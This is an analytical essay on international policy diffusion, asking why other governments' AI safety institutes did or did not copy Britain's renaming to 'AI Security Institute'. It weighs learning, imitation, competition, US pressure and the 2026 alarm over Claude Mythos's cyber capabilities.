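Simmons and colleagues distinguish learning about means, where a government finds a better way to reach its goal, from learning about ends, where it decides that the goal was wrong. There is good evidence that Japan and Australia learned about means, since both used the British institute as a guide to testing and research, but little sign that either learned from Britain that "safety" was the wrong goal.

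Research on how governments abandon policies suggests why. Volden's *Failures* (2016) compared pairs of US states, using data on welfare-to-work policies in all 50 states from 1997 to 2002. If both states had a policy and it failed in one, for instance because few welfare recipients found jobs or poverty did not fall, the other was much more likely to drop it. The effect was stronger when the other state was ideologically similar to the first and when it had a more professional legislature.

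Britain and the US did not give other governments a failure of this kind to learn from. Kyle said the British institute's work would not change, and Lutnick complained about censorship without showing that the American institute's tests had gone wrong. Officials in Ottawa or Tokyo would have seen two governments change a word and continue most of the testing. Australia is the clearest case against this kind of learning. Like Britain, it had a centre-left government, and its officials knew about the British change, yet they used the name Britain had given up.

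Governments may also learn from each other whether a decision is politically useful. Gilardi and Wasserfallen write that decision makers filter other countries' experience through their own ideology. If the new name helped Kyle with voters or with Washington, a similar change might have appealed to ministers elsewhere, regardless of its effect on testing. No minister in the other eight has publicly given that reason, though ministers rarely admit to such motives.

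### Practical concerns and justifications

A government can also adopt another's way of describing a problem without copying its policy. Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest looked for this in more than 52,000 newspaper paragraphs about smoking bans, published in 49 US states between 1996 and 2013. They used software to sort the text by topic, then checked whether a topic became more or less common in a state as more of the states it usually followed adopted bans.

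Coverage of practical topics changed. Newspapers wrote less about harm to bars and restaurants, probably because the predicted losses had not happened elsewhere, and more about casinos and enforcement, where other states had had problems. Coverage of the two main moral topics, health and personal freedom, hardly changed, although the researchers had expected both to fade as people came to take the arguments for granted.

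Something similar seems to have happened with AI institutes. Japan, South Korea and Australia became concerned with agents and with AI that can carry out cyber-attacks, as Britain did. But countries justified their institutes differently. Japan presented trustworthy AI as a commercial advantage, Australia was keeping a promise it had made in Seoul, and Canada's minister called sovereignty a form of safety. Officials can pick up a practical concern from another country's test results, but they need a justification that persuades people at home.

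Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest studied whether laws in some states affected how newspapers in others described the issue. They did not test whether one state's description affected another's, and they say their method can't do so. The British change was mostly a change of description, so it falls largely outside what they measured. The correlations they found also don't establish that the laws caused the differences in newspaper coverage.

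### Who should have copied first

Shipan and Volden explain the difference between learning and imitation with two children. One sees somebody touch a hot burner and learns to avoid it. The other sees his older brother jump off the garage roof and jumps too, without thinking about what will happen. Learning focuses on the action, while imitation focuses on the person who took it.

In their data on American cities, smaller ones were more likely to imitate and less able to learn. If countries behaved the same way, those with small institutes should have copied the British label soonest. Simmons and colleagues add that governments tend to imitate countries they feel close to, such as those with a shared language and history. Canada and Australia share both with Britain, and all three belong to the Five Eyes. Canada and Australia also each had a small institute or were about to create one, so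 if imitation explained the pattern, they should have been the first to switch to "security".

Neither did. If imitation fades as early among countries as it did among the cities, any wave of copying should also have come in 2025. The Canadian agreement with Britain came 20 months after Kyle's announcement, and Britain helped write it.

One reason may be that there was no single model to copy. A government that wanted to look like its leading peers had to choose between Britain's "security" and the US's "standards and innovation", and the American name came with a political task that many US allies would not have wanted. Imitation fits the earlier period of 2023 and 2024 better, because Britain and the US then used the same name. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries set up organisations like the British one, "often with UK assistance". That help makes it hard to tell imitation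 from learning, though, since British officials presumably passed on methods as well as a name.

### Competition for investment

Simmons and colleagues expect competition to spread a policy only if it can affect trade or investment fairly soon. They also expect governments to watch their economic equals more closely than the great powers. Renaming an AI safety institute fits neither expectation well. Most of these institutes cannot regulate anyone, so adding "security" to the name gives companies little reason to move their laboratories.

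Binding rules are a better test because they impose costs on companies, and in 2026 South Korea, the EU and Australia all moved to strengthen theirs. Governments that were mainly afraid of losing AI companies to the US would probably have weakened them. The EU may be less worried about this because companies can't easily give up such a large market, but that explanation is less convincing for Australia, whose market is smaller.

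Competition shaped Japan's plans for its AI industry and South Korea's new frontier model, but neither government renamed its institute to pursue them. In Japan, competition may even have helped preserve "safety" as a selling point.

### Pressure from Washington

Nothing in the 2025 technology agreements suggests that the US wanted its partners to rename their institutes, so the argument that it coerced them over names is weak. Within the network, the US did ask for the word "standards", but its request was unsuccessful.

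Simmons and colleagues also describe softer forms of coercion, in which a powerful country controls information or expertise that others need. This fits the politics of AI in 2026 much better, because most of the strongest models were American and the US government could decide who received them. In 2025, Bae and Kim expected US export policy to put indirect pressure on South Korea. They also thought American and British work on AI in defence and cyber security might set the standards that allies had to meet.

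After Washington briefly restricted exports of several advanced models, South Korea tried to become less dependent on the US. Its science minister said on 16 July 2026 that the country would build its own AI model for cyber security by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park Chan-kyong, 2026) placed the plan among similar investments in Japan, Britain, Canada and the EU. American pressure therefore pushed an ally towards security work, but this doesn't fit a theory of coercion, because nothing indicates that Washington wanted Seoul to build a rival system.

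Britain's experience also gave other governments little reason to think that a new name would please Washington. Nineteen months after Britain put "security" in its institute's name, the institute's access to models still depended on decisions made in the US. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American organisations had access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that British officials saw the company as falling into line with the Trump administration. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

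### The alarm over Mythos

Governments may have been responding to the same event rather than to one another, a possibility that none of the four routes covers. The best candidate is the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 and gave it to a small group of organisations instead of releasing it publicly. The British institute was the only body outside the US with access to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The institute published its results on 13 April. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated cyber-attack. It also succeeded almost three-quarters of the time on tasks that no model could do before April 2025, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). On 15 April the British government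 warned business leaders in an open letter, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic’s Mythos*.

The alarm spread quickly beyond AI specialists. Within two weeks, the Miami Herald described a "global scramble". The governor of the Bank of England said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open", and the European Central Bank began asking banks about their defences. Canada's finance minister compared the threat to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

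Japan was slower. Takaichi gave her instructions on cyber defence on 12 May, five weeks after the announcement. Two days later, the country's financial regulator held the first meeting of a working group that included the Bank of Japan, the three largest banks and Anthropic's Japanese office. Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos “Race Against Time”* (2026) also quotes the opposition leader Takahiro Anno complaining that Britain had called on its financial institutions to act within about a week. In South Korea, the vice chairman of the financial regulator met the security chiefs of major financial companies on 22 May and told them that no company could be fully immune and that they needed to keep up basic protective habits, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman presides over meeting on cybersecurity risks* (2026).

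### Separating the shock from diffusion

If the British and American changes pushed other governments towards security, those governments' new security work should have started between February 2025 and early April 2026. If Mythos did, it should have started after 7 April.

Some of the changes began too early for Mythos to have caused them. South Korea set up its AI security group in March 2025, and Takaichi ordered the expansion of Japan's institute that December. Australia planned its institute's work with the intelligence services before the institute opened. Mythos better explains why governments acted much faster after April. Within about six weeks, Japan had a national package for critical infrastructure and South Korea's financial regulator had discussed its own measures.

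The early decisions don't prove that the change spread from the UK and US either, because earlier security incidents could also explain them. Japanese officials cited the spying campaign of September 2025 when they planned their institute's new security work. Australia's later expansion also had a separate trigger, the Medicare incident.

Governments mostly relied on financial regulators, central banks and cyber agencies to lead the response, with the Japanese institute in a supporting role. This is what we would expect if they were worried about their banks, since they would turn to whoever already protected them. If they had been copying Britain's institute, they would have given the new security tasks to their own institutes. The choice of agencies is stronger evidence of a shared threat than the dates alone, because it does not depend on knowing exactly when officials began to worry.

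Neither explanation fits the European Union well. Just Security objected that the EU could not enforce the AI Act's duties on models such as Mythos until August 2026, which left months for people to misuse the technology. The EU had set that date in law long before the alarm over Mythos. European activity would therefore jump soon after Mythos, but not because of Anthropic or Britain.

Two theoretical studies support this caution. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares a mathematical model in which governments learn only from their own experience with a version in which they also learn from one another's experiments. The two versions produced such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Adam used a computer simulation to show that researchers who look for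 clusters of similar policies may find diffusion where there is none. Several countries added cyber tests in the same year, which is a cluster of this kind.

But the shock and diffusion were partly connected. Governments learned how serious Mythos was partly from the British institute's tests, because few others could run their own. Anno judged his government's speed by Britain's, and Kendall said that other countries wanted to learn from the institute. Simmons and colleagues note more generally that governments must still decide how to respond to a shared shock and may look to one another when they do. Here the shock made British expertise more valuable, and other governments wanted the institute's testing rather than its name.

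### What the names show about the agreement of 2023 and 2024

Names alone don't show that the members who kept "safety" believed in the original idea, or that Britain and the US never did. A government may keep a name because it is committed to it, because the law makes it hard to change, because nobody has got round to changing it, or because no minister cares, and each reason would leave different evidence.

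| Reason for keeping the name | Evidence that would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Officials considered another name and rejected it, or kept the old one at some cost | Japan, Singapore and South Korea defended "safety" in the network in July 2025, then accepted its removal by December |
| Legal lock-in | Officials wanted a new name but could not get it through parliament | South Korea's parliament renamed another body in the same law, and no known bill would rename the institute |
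| Inertia | The name survived because nobody revised the institute's purpose | Japan and Canada both wrote new plans for their institutes and kept the names |
| Little political attention | Small budgets, few ministerial statements, no debate | South Korea planned to spend far less on AI safety and trust than on AI performance |

Legal lock-in and pure inertia look like the weakest explanations. It is harder to choose between conviction and inattention. The three Asian members cared enough about the word to argue for it, but they gave way within five months. Australia's decision is better evidence of commitment, because the government had to choose a name and knew the alternatives, but officials may simply have reused the wording of an old promise. The passages that the Australian government redacted from its briefing might show which explanation is right, and so might Japanese or Canadian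 records of any discussion about a new name.

A changed name is just as ambiguous. The AI Security Institute still describes its aim as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and in October 2026 the minister for AI titled a speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

Sociologists who study decoupling would expect gaps like this. When outsiders can't easily judge an organisation's results, its support depends partly on whether it looks the way people expect. Its leaders adopt the expected titles and structures, keep the goals vague and discourage close inspection, while the staff do whatever work is practical. An AI safety institute is an extreme case because nobody can count the disasters it has prevented.

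The same reasoning applies to the original wave of institutes. In 2024 a government could set one up because serious AI powers were expected to have one, before it knew what the institute would do. Kenya joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without having an institute. The network's mission statement called its members "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety", but did not define safety. Governments therefore agreed more on having a technical body that could test models than on what the tests were for.

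Gilardi distinguishes diffusion from convergence, in which policies become more alike. The institutes converged quickly in 2023 and 2024, but that does not show how strongly each government held the view behind its institute. The renamings of 2025 were only a weak test of this, because the other members gave up almost nothing by keeping the old name. A government would face a harder test if it had to cut its institute's budget and choose between work on loss of control and work on cyber-attacks. To judge the result, outsiders would need to know how many staff worked on each subject before and after the cut.
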